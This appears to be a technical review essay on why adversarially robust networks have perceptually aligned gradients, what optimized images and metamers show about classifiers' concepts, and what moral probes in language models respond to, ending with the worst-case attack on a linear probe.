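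They also checked whether the gradients reflect what the network uses, since a gradient can look meaningful even when it doesn't. They erased the pixels that a network's gradient ranked as most important, retrained a classifier on what was left and measured how much accuracy it lost. Gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks were mostly better at identifying important pixels, but the networks themselves were less accurate.

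*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that, on handwritten digits, the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space was 0.68 for a robust network and 0.31 for an ordinary one. These figures need a baseline because even a random vector has some part in the tangent space, as *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) points out.

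### The signal manifold and two theorems

The fullest account comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They define two quantities for a class score f at a picture x. Relative off-manifold robustness compares the effect of the off-manifold part of some random noise u with the effect of all of it:

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ₁, where u_off = (I − Pₓ)u

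On-manifold gradient alignment is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

‖∇f(x) − Pₓ∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

Smaller values are better for both. If a gradient has an on-manifold part of length 3 and an off-manifold part of length 4, the second ratio is 16/25, or 0.64. Shrinking the off-manifold part to length 1 reduces the ratio to 0.1.

Theorem 1 states that the two ratios are equal for normally distributed noise as its size shrinks to zero. For tiny noise, the score changes by the dot product of the gradient and the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves the second ratio. The proof works for any way of splitting the space into perpendicular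 parts, so it doesn't rely on any property of images. For larger noise, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still be uninformative, because changing the wallpaper behind a dog also produces a realistic picture. Srinivas and colleagues divide each picture x into a signal and a distractor using a mask m(x), which is 1 for some pixels and 0 for the rest. The distractor, x ⊙ (1 − m(x)), where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, must be statistically independent of the label. The signal, x ⊙ m(x), is the smallest remainder that makes this possible. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the signal is the animal. The signal manifold is the part of the data manifold that corresponds to the signal.

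Theorem 2 concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how each class produces its pictures. Its gradients lie on the signal manifold. The proof begins with the form of Bayes' rule that Ganz and colleagues used, with its last term written out class by class:

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The directions on the right lie along the data manifold by definition, so a weighted sum of them does too. In the distractor pixels, the direction is the same for every class, because the background doesn't depend on the label. Since the weights p(j | x) add up to one, the sum cancels the first term there, and only the signal remains. The Bayes-optimal classifier is undefined off the manifold, where every class has probability zero. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a little noise to the data, which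 gives every picture some probability.

Two hypotheses connect the theorems to real networks: that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold, and that robust training makes networks robust off that manifold. The second is surprising because robust training penalizes sensitivity in all directions alike. But consider a network trained with a penalty on the size of its gradient, one of the simpler routes to robustness:

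loss + λ‖on-manifold gradient‖² + λ‖off-manifold gradient‖²

Classifying the training pictures requires some sensitivity along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient too far raises the loss, while shrinking the off-manifold part does not. This argument is exact for linear models, where a penalty on squared weights makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a change perpendicular to all of them does not affect the score. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof and rely on experiments.

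### Measuring alignment, and three regimes of robustness

The ideal test would compare a network's gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, but nobody has that classifier, so Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model instead. Its denoiser D turns a noisy picture x into a cleaner one, and (D(x, σ) − x)/σ² estimates the direction in which x becomes more probable. They set σ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for small ImageNet pictures, values chosen beforehand because they gave the best-looking estimates. They compared these directions with a network's gradients using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on the activations of an older image classifier. LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity well, but no people judged the gradients themselves.

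They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses each CIFAR-10 picture to 128 numbers, which gives a 128-dimensional tangent space. A random direction would have about 4 percent of its squared length there. They then trained ResNet-18 networks at many levels of robustness, using gradient penalties, randomized smoothing or PGD, with ten random seeds, and measured how much the output moved under changes of a fixed size along the manifold and away from it. All the methods led through the same three regimes:

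| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than along it, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along it | Roughly constant | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

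The argument about the penalty predicts the decline under excessive robustness. Once little off-manifold sensitivity remains, a stronger penalty can only reduce the network's response to changes that matter. Similarity also rose and then fell on small ImageNet images.

In another experiment, each picture contained a handwritten digit as the signal and, above or below it, the letter "A" as a distractor that carried no information about the label. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that robust training favors the signal manifold over the data manifold as a whole, at least when the letter is the same in every picture.

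### What the explanation requires

The data have to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Otherwise a network has hardly any off-manifold directions to ignore, and the contrast between the two kinds of sensitivity disappears. Photographs probably meet this condition, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports a near-chance match between robust networks and natural images, which suggests that robust training captures only part of the images' structure. Whether a language model's activations meet the condition has to be tested separately.

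For gradients to be recognizable, the labels also have to depend on something people can see. On this point, the manifold account conflicts with the evidence for non-robust features. In Theorem 2, the signal is whatever carries information about the label, visible or not. If invisible patterns carry some of that information, a Bayes-optimal classifier would use them, and its gradients would look partly like noise. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) makes the related point that when classes overlap along the manifold, the best classifier has to use directions off it, which ordinary training learns too slowly to place the boundary well.

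If adversarial training simply moved networks closer to the Bayes-optimal classifier, they should become more accurate, but on full datasets they become less accurate. The manifold measurements may still be consistent with this drop, because an autoencoder that reduces each image to 128 numbers discards faint detail, so predictive patterns that people can't see are counted as lying off the manifold. Robust gradients would then be recognizable partly because the network no longer uses some information that a perfect classifier would use.

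Visible patterns can also mislead. Srinivas and colleagues note that if a dataset mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, the background predicts the class and becomes part of the signal. Similarly, even a perfect classifier of moral text could respond to warm wording that always accompanies descriptions of help, and its gradient would look sensible to a reader.

Finally, robust training changed every layer of the network in all of these experiments, and the gradient with respect to the pixels passes through all of them. Gorton and Lewis's account also depends on a change in how the network arranges its features. Adversarially training only a linear probe leaves the layers beneath it unchanged, so these results alone give no reason to expect recognizable gradients from it.

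## Does a recognizable optimized image show that the classifier has the human concept?

When a search against a robust classifier produces a picture that people recognize as a dog, the picture does not by itself show that the classifier has the human concept of a dog. A classifier with that concept would label everything people call a dog as a dog, and nothing else. Robust accuracy covers only small changes to test images. An optimized image gives evidence about what the classifier labels as a dog beyond that range, but it is only one of a vast number of images that get a high score, and the others may look nothing like it.

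### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure that whole set in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as all the images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90 percent confidence:

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where D is the number of pixel values in an image. To draw a sample, they start from pure noise, with every pixel value chosen at random between 0 and 1. From there they follow the gradient of log p(c | x), as in PGD but without a budget, and stop as soon as the confidence passes 0.9.

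They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. Their main measure is the participation ratio, which depends on the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix):

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples have a variance of 1 in each of two directions and none in the others, d is 4/2, or 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one direction.

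Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, have a participation ratio of about 10, out of 3,072 dimensions. For an ordinarily trained network with 95 percent accuracy, the perceptual manifold of each class has a ratio of about 3,060, and samples from it look like noise. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because the volume of a region typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

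The figure of 3,060 is close to the participation ratio of pure noise, about 3,072, and the search stops at the first image that passes the threshold. The figure may therefore reflect how close the network's "cat" region is to almost any noise image more than it reflects the region's shape. The figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset, but people can also recognize cats in drawings or through a layer of speckle. Still, nobody would call the noise samples cats, so the ordinary network clearly lacks the human concept.

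Having a region close to everything also makes a network easy to fool, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10 images, the first term is about 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The second term depends on the ellipsoid's size. Measurements on 18 networks followed the same pattern: the squared distance from noise to the manifold was about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and fell toward zero as the dimension rose.

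More robust networks had manifolds with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for that. But even the most robust had an average participation ratio of about 250. Recognizable samples appeared only in the classes with the lowest dimensions, as four of the networks illustrate:

| Robust accuracy (percent) | Participation ratio | Examples of recognizable classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,060 | None |
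| 43 | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60 | Dog 307, horse 289 | Dog, horse |
| 71 | Horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 | Horse, dog, deer |

The second row is surprising because the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had similar robust accuracy, and early robust networks were known for their recognizable images. The starting point probably explains some of the difference. Tsipras and colleagues started from real photographs, and Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry seeds that already had the class's typical colors and layout. Noise has no such structure, although Gaziv and colleagues did get many recognizable pictures from it with an ImageNet network.

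The study's most useful control uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP scores an image against a text by the cosine of the angle between the vectors it computes for them. Real photographs score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that score at least 0.6. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise. Their participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the samples vary along, was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The results for a string of random letters were statistically indistinguishable from these. No image corresponds to random letters, so a very high score is no evidence that a model has a concept of the target. Researchers could run the same control on a moral probe by optimizing text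 against a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

### Matching activations instead of scores

A class score is a single number, which many unrelated images can reach. Matching all of a photograph's activations at a layer is harder. In vision science, "metamers" are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear as one color. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a photograph. From that layer on, the network processes the two images in almost the same way. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they recognize objects, people should see the same kind of object in both.

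People recognized metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photographs. But their accuracy was close to chance when they had to choose among 16 categories for metamers from the last layers of ten standard networks. Metamers from networks trained without labels, or trained to rely on shape instead of texture, were no easier to recognize.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable to people in all five vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested, while training on random changes of the same size did not. In networks that recognize speech, it helped more when the adversary altered an intermediate representation of the sound instead of the sound wave. Still, metamers from the last layers never became as recognizable as natural images. As in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues, the forced-choice task makes recognition look better than it is.

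Across all networks, more robust ones had more recognizable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One blurs its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with filters modeled on the primary visual cortex. The two resisted attacks about equally well, but people found the blurring version's metamers much easier to recognize. These results come from experiments with participants, so they are stronger evidence than the samples that Salvatore and colleagues judged by eye.

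The separation makes sense because a network can pass either test and fail the other. A robust network gives the same answer to images that look the same to people, while the metamer test checks whether images that produce the same response in the network also look like the same kind of thing to people. Passing the metamer test also proves little by itself. A layer that copied its input would recognize nothing but would pass perfectly, since only the original photograph would produce the same output.

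Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognize tended to be those that people recognized. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, instead canceled the quirks by optimizing each image against several networks in turn. With ordinary convolutional networks, this produced recognizable metamers even for late layers, without adversarial training. These images reflect what the networks have in common, so they are weak evidence about any one of them. Robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often misclassified. An image can therefore look natural and still lack the details that other classifiers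 use to identify its class.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered photographs along directions taken from an adversarially trained network and adjusted the changes according to whether participants could see them. Participants were less sensitive to changes in the network's early-layer features than in its late-layer features. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers match human vision less well, even in a network chosen for its resemblance to human vision.

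### Recognizable images from a classifier that is easy to fool

If recognizable images showed that a classifier draws the same distinctions as people, small changes to an image should not fool it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes this as the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, under which a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. Fort presented the work as a "baby version" of the general alignment problem in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum.

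Their classifier receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and changes of color and contrast. Linear probes at many layers each score the classes. A voting rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and uses the third-highest for each class, so that one overconfident layer cannot decide the outcome. The design relies on the observation that an attack fooling the probe at one layer mostly leaves the probes at distant layers unaffected.

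The strongest version of the defense without adversarial training kept about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Optimizing images against the defense, starting from plain gray, produced recognizable apples and girls, while the same optimization against a leading adversarially trained network produced only suggestive patterns. When the starting image was a photograph of a pear and the target was "apple", the optimization added an edge that divided the pear into two apples.

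Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks. The randomness and the voting rule cause gradient masking, which means that the gradient at a given image rarely leads toward the nearest adversarial example. A search that follows it fails even though such examples exist. Zhang and colleagues trained the public version of the defense on CIFAR-10 and strengthened the attack step by step, using 100 test images:

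| Attack | Robust accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the votes | 32.6 |
| Also averaging the gradient over the random changes | 27.5 |
| Also using more steps and a different loss | 11.3 |

Combining this with a second attack lowered the figure to 10.9 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 47.9 to 13.6 percent.

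The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that a bug had allowed changes up to 20 times the permitted size. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. In Fort's preliminary test, a larger version of the defense had more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100.

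Fort also objects that some successful attacks should not count as the classifier's failures, because they change what people see too. At a lecture, audience members choosing from a short list of classes agreed with the classifier that an altered picture of a house showed a road and that one of the sea showed a mountain. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives this objection some independent support. It estimates from a small human study that people's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90 percent, because some permitted changes produce pictures that no longer fit their labels. If that estimate applies here, it would explain about ten points of lost accuracy, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 62 to 11 percent. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their adversarial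 changes were interpretable.

The defense is therefore a counterexample to the hypothesis. Ganz and colleagues did make networks more robust by training them for aligned gradients, so robustness and aligned gradients often occur together. But they don't do so reliably enough to infer robustness from a set of recognizable images.

### How much of the picture comes from the search

The defense's use of several resolutions may explain many of its recognizable images, because changing the resolution of the search can make even an ordinary model's optimized images recognizable. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, did this with CLIP models that had no robust training. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they build the image from layers at many resolutions, from a single block of color up to the full 224 × 224 pixels:

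I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Here Pᵣ is a small picture with r × r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once to raise the CLIP score for a text. It also shifts the image randomly and adds noise at every step.

The coarse layers affect how much each kind of pattern changes in one step. The search can still reach any image, because the full-resolution layer can produce any pattern. By the chain rule, the gradient for one value in a coarse layer is a weighted sum of the gradients for all the pixels it affects. Gradients of +1 and −1 on neighboring pixels, as in speckle, cancel in this sum, while small gradients of the same sign across an area of sky add up. The search therefore makes large changes to broad shapes before it adds much speckle.

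For one text prompt, optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. Adding random shifts and noise and using several CLIP models produced some structure, but only the full method produced a coherent picture. With other prompts, it produced images of volcanic eruptions and winter nights in Cambridge. Yet Salvatore and colleagues got only noise from the same type of CLIP model. Fort and Whitaker point out that the images matching a description include both natural pictures and noise. The search method determines which kind appears, so a recognizable volcano doesn't show that CLIP would give noise a low score.

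Ordinary ImageNet classifiers behave similarly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the multi-resolution search on seven of them together, and the AI models GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced identified the target in all eight test pictures.

Even statistical measures of naturalness can reflect the search. In photographs, the strength of a pattern falls with the square of its spatial frequency, so broad shapes dominate fine detail. Salvatore and colleagues found that samples from robust networks follow this law more closely than samples from ordinary networks, which have a flat spectrum like noise. But Fort and Whitaker's images from models without robust training also follow the law closely.

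The experimenters' choices also shape what the image shows. Fort and Whitaker lowered the score of images that matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP otherwise tends to give higher scores to images with the requested words written in them. They also raised the score of images that matched terms such as "volumetric lighting". Someone who sees only the final image would not learn that written words also score well.

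Adversarial training itself still makes optimized images easier to recognize. Tsipras and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues ran the same search against ordinary and robust networks, so the search cannot explain the difference between the resulting images. Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the search for an ordinary network's metamers. This made the metamers easier to recognize, but not as easy as those of an adversarially trained network. In text, a fluency constraint can likewise make optimized inputs easier to recognize, so comparing an ordinary probe with a hardened one requires the same constraint for both.

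### What a recognizable image establishes

A recognizable image is good evidence that the classifier's score rises with some features that people also use to recognize the class, if the same search gives noise for an ordinary network and for a meaningless target.

But the image does not show that the score depends on those features alone. The robust network whose optimized images were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer still had perceptual manifolds with many more dimensions than real photographs of these animals. A typical example also does not show where the classifier's boundaries between classes are. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that robust ImageNet classifiers can have category boundaries that differ substantially from people's. The study covers only existing networks evaluated with one L∞ budget, 4/255, but one robust network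 with such boundaries is enough to show that robustness does not guarantee human categories. The paper concludes that only direct comparison with human judgments can establish a match.

The same limits apply to text. Suppose a search against a hardened moral probe produced a readable story about someone returning a lost wallet. If searches against an ordinary probe and a probe trained on arbitrary labels produced nothing similar, the story would show that the hardened probe responds to something in it, perhaps honesty or the owner's gratitude. To find out whether the probe picks out goodness, researchers would also have to search for high-scoring texts from many starting points, with and without the fluency constraint. They would then need people's judgments on cases near the probe's threshold, such as a lie told to spare someone's feelings.

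## What do moral probes in language models respond to before any hardening?

Researchers have built two kinds of moral probe. A subject-matter probe separates text about moral matters from neutral text. An evaluation probe separates acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct, so it is the only one of the two that could be a probe of goodness.

### Probes for moral subject matter

Reblitz-Richardson trained six subject-matter probes, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to separate sentences about its concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. At its best layer in OLMo-2 1B, each probe classified all its test sentences correctly, though there were only 16 per probe.

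The six moral probes have distinct directions that share a component, rather than a single direction for "this is about morality". The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.26 over all pairs of moral probes, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes trained in the same way on non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average cosine of only 0.013.

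The shared component may be emotional charge instead of morality. Testing this would require probes for emotional but non-moral text, a control that Reblitz-Richardson mentions but did not run. The comparison is also uneven, because care and fairness have more in common than tense and topic do. The result also depends on the choice of neutral text, since contrasting the non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences raised their average cosine to 0.53, above the moral figure.

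With only 64 training sentences in 2,048 dimensions, the directions could also have been mostly noise. In Reblitz-Richardson's resampling check, the average cosine between the original and retrained directions was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers, above 0.8 in nine of the other ten, and 0.79 in the remaining one. Resampling moves a direction by roughly 35 to 40 degrees, so a hardened probe would have to move further than that to show a change beyond sampling noise.

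Even this check is lenient, because each resample reuses about 64 percent of the original sentence pairs. Fresh sentences are a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from a separate set of published moral vignettes, and their cosines with the directions from the original sentences were only 0.07 to 0.21. Chance would give lower cosines in so many dimensions, and estimates from five vignettes per concern were bound to be noisy. Still, two reasonable datasets for "care" gave directions about 80 degrees apart.

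The probes' scores also depended on the style of the text. On short stories about dilemmas, the probe directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner more than 95 percent of the time. But the cutoffs learned from plain sentences no longer worked, and the authority and loyalty probes classified the stories at close to chance. One story, in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, counts as moral text whether or not the nurse did right.

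### Moral wrongs and breaches of convention

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a narrower contrast in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five foundations (the same list without liberty), they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios in which somebody violates it, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They averaged the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for scenarios that break only a social convention:

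v = mean(moral violations) − mean(breaches of convention)

The score of any other text is the dot product of its activation with v, scaled to length one. The direction v separates one kind of wrong from another, not right from wrong. Because the scenarios describe violations, a high score on the "care" direction would indicate cruelty rather than kindness.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In the seven models without instruction tuning, the scores of moral posts and comparison posts differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer, so the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. In the model with the clearest separation, a moral post outscored a comparison post about 66 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

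The scenarios for the five foundations were not consistently more negative in wording than those about convention, according to a sentiment tool based on word lists, so the directions probably don't just track negative words. But the tool doesn't measure how serious an offense is. Mocking an amputee is worse than most breaches of convention, so the directions may partly reflect severity.

They also tested for causation by adding one foundation's direction to a model's activation, or subtracting it, while the model filled in a moral questionnaire. They used seven strengths of up to 20 percent of the activation's typical length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the questionnaire score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength. This success rate is somewhat inflated, because they tried every layer and counted a combination if any layer passed. Accuracy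 on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced each direction with the sum of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to it. These sums moved the questionnaire scores more than the original directions did in 17 of 20 combinations. The experiments are good evidence that such directions influence how much weight a model's answers give to care or loyalty. Reblitz-Richardson ran similar checks without a comparison to random directions and treats the results as preliminary.

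### A shared system for good and bad

The main difficulty for an evaluation probe is that a model may use the same internal signal for every kind of good and bad. Liga and colleagues tested this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of phrases. The two phrases differ morally in 80 pairs and by another norm in 107, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). The other 40 pairs describe better and worse things or situations, without judging anybody's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended reading.

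The study concentrates on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model, the researchers had picked out ten heads that seemed to matter most for moral answers. To measure a head's effect on a new pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase, then recorded how far the model's verdict moved. Nearly every head had a larger effect on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones, which would make almost any head look moral. They therefore divided each effect by the total for all heads:

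share of head h on pair i = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|

where eᵢₕ is the effect of head h on pair i and k runs over all the heads in the model. If the ten heads were specifically moral, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". Silencing the ten heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by about a quarter, and by no less for the other norms than for morality.

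The heads also matter for text that the researchers did not write. The researchers tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday situations labeled acceptable (training an enormous dog to shake hands) or unacceptable (smothering a crying baby). Silencing the ten heads reduced the gap between the models' scores for the two groups by 37 to 39 percent, while silencing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent. The result was weaker when models had to choose between options A and B, where the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models.

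In the result most relevant to probes, Liga and colleagues computed directions by subtracting the average activation for the worse versions from the average for the better versions, which is also a simple way to build an evaluation probe. The direction from moral pairs was similar to the direction from pairs about other norms, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. In all 14 models, adding the direction for other norms to the model's activation made its moral, other normative and descriptive verdicts more favorable.

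The models do represent which standard is at stake. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", the models gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81 to 92 percent of the time. The researchers also wrote "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin 90 percent of the time.

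A probe could therefore use this information, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. If every training example concerns morality, a probe for "good by any standard" can fit the labels as well as a probe for "morally good". Adding examples of good and bad manners, planning and craftsmanship, all labeled as non-moral, would favor a probe that separates the two.

### Rival properties

An evaluation probe could pick out at least four properties other than moral goodness, and hardening could favor any of them, depending on which changes the adversary is allowed to make.

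| Rival property | Text that would score too high |
|---|---|
| General evaluation | A neatly trimmed hedge |
| Moral vocabulary | A harvest with the word "morally" attached |
| Good or bad fortune | Somebody winning a raffle |
| Social approval | Popular conduct that harms an outsider |

The evidence is strongest for general evaluation. In addition to the evidence from shared heads and a shared direction, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) found the main axis along which one model's activations vary when it supports or opposes statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." Positions on this axis correlated at 0.96 with those on an axis for the pleasantness of words, and at 0.995 with those on an axis for the truth of statements about alphabetical order. Pushing activations along the axis changed the model's choices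 between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". A probe trained on verdicts may therefore also pick up the model's agreement with a claim. This concern applies most directly to activations recorded as the model gives an answer, because that is when Lu and colleagues measured them.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found a limit to this mixing. They built an evaluation direction from 48 morally good and 48 morally bad actions, and its scores correlated with human ratings of 464 other scenarios. They then varied the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds, or added a cheap or expensive object to the scene. In the three models they analyzed most closely, scores on the moral direction depended on the deed, not on the grammar or the price.

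Moral value influenced models' ratings of grammar and price, rather than the other way around. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the model's activations, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. A moral probe may thus be insensitive to good grammar but still respond to qualities of conduct such as good manners or planning.

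Emotional tone is harder to exclude. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models? (2026)* had narrators express emotions unrelated to the act in question. Positive emotions raised the models' ratings of moral acceptability and negative ones lowered them, reversing up to 20 percent of yes-or-no judgments. More capable models were less susceptible. The study measured the models' answers rather than probe scores, but its results suggest that the warm wording in the toy case is a realistic worry.

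The evidence for a response to moral vocabulary differs between sparse autoencoder features and attention heads. The autoencoder features that Liga and colleagues had identified as moral were 70 to 99 percent as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones when both ended in "morally". A phrase about a harvest after steady rain activated them almost as much as a phrase about a theft. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its former level. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed features that respond to the content. The attention heads did not depend on the word, since their share without it was still four to five times that of random heads.

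A probe applied to plain descriptions can't rely on a final "morally", but it can still rely on other wording. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models (2026)*, the predictions of probes trained on ETHICS correlated only weakly between scenarios and their paraphrases, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also changed whether the model preferred the option labeled A or B, which suggests that the directions encoded more than ethics.

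Another 58 pairs tested for a response to good or bad fortune. In these, something happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody's conduct is judged. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. With it, their share was 11 percent larger on the pairs about norms. Some of what looks like judgment of conduct is therefore a response to things going well or badly for somebody. Yu and colleagues similarly found that some of the features closest to their moral directions respond to natural disasters and injuries, with no wrongdoer involved.

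Neither study tested a trained evaluation probe on such cases, and common training examples would not separate fortune from goodness. For example, Cho and colleagues used smuggling clean water into a besieged city as a good deed and setting off a tsunami as a bad one. A useful test would pair kind acts that end badly with cruel acts that happen to help someone.

Social approval has been tested least directly. Liga and colleagues included 22 etiquette pairs and tried "socially" in place of "morally". The same heads handled both, so the models use much of the same mechanism to judge manners and morals. But good manners and good morals rarely conflict in such phrases, and none of these studies varied approval and goodness independently. Separating the two would require cases where they conflict, such as exposing misconduct at a popular institution.

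## What does adversarial training do to a probe on a language model?

An ordinary moral probe may respond to tone, manners or good fortune as well as to good conduct. Whether adversarial training could remove these responses depends on how it changes the probe's weights. For a linear probe on a frozen language model (one whose own weights stay fixed), the adversary's best attack can be calculated exactly, so training does not need projected gradient descent.

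### The worst case for a linear probe

Let the label y be +1 for acceptable conduct and −1 for unacceptable conduct. The margin y(w·h + b) is positive when the probe is right. If an adversary adds a change δ to the activation, the margin changes by y(w·δ). When the size of δ, measured in some norm, is at most ε, the worst possible margin is

min over δ of y(w·(h + δ) + b) = y(w·h + b) − ε‖w‖∗

Here ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm, the largest value of w·δ when δ has size 1. For a p-norm, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual for any norm, so the formula isn't limited to p-norms. The same δ is worst for every acceptable text, whatever its h, and −δ is worst for every unacceptable one.
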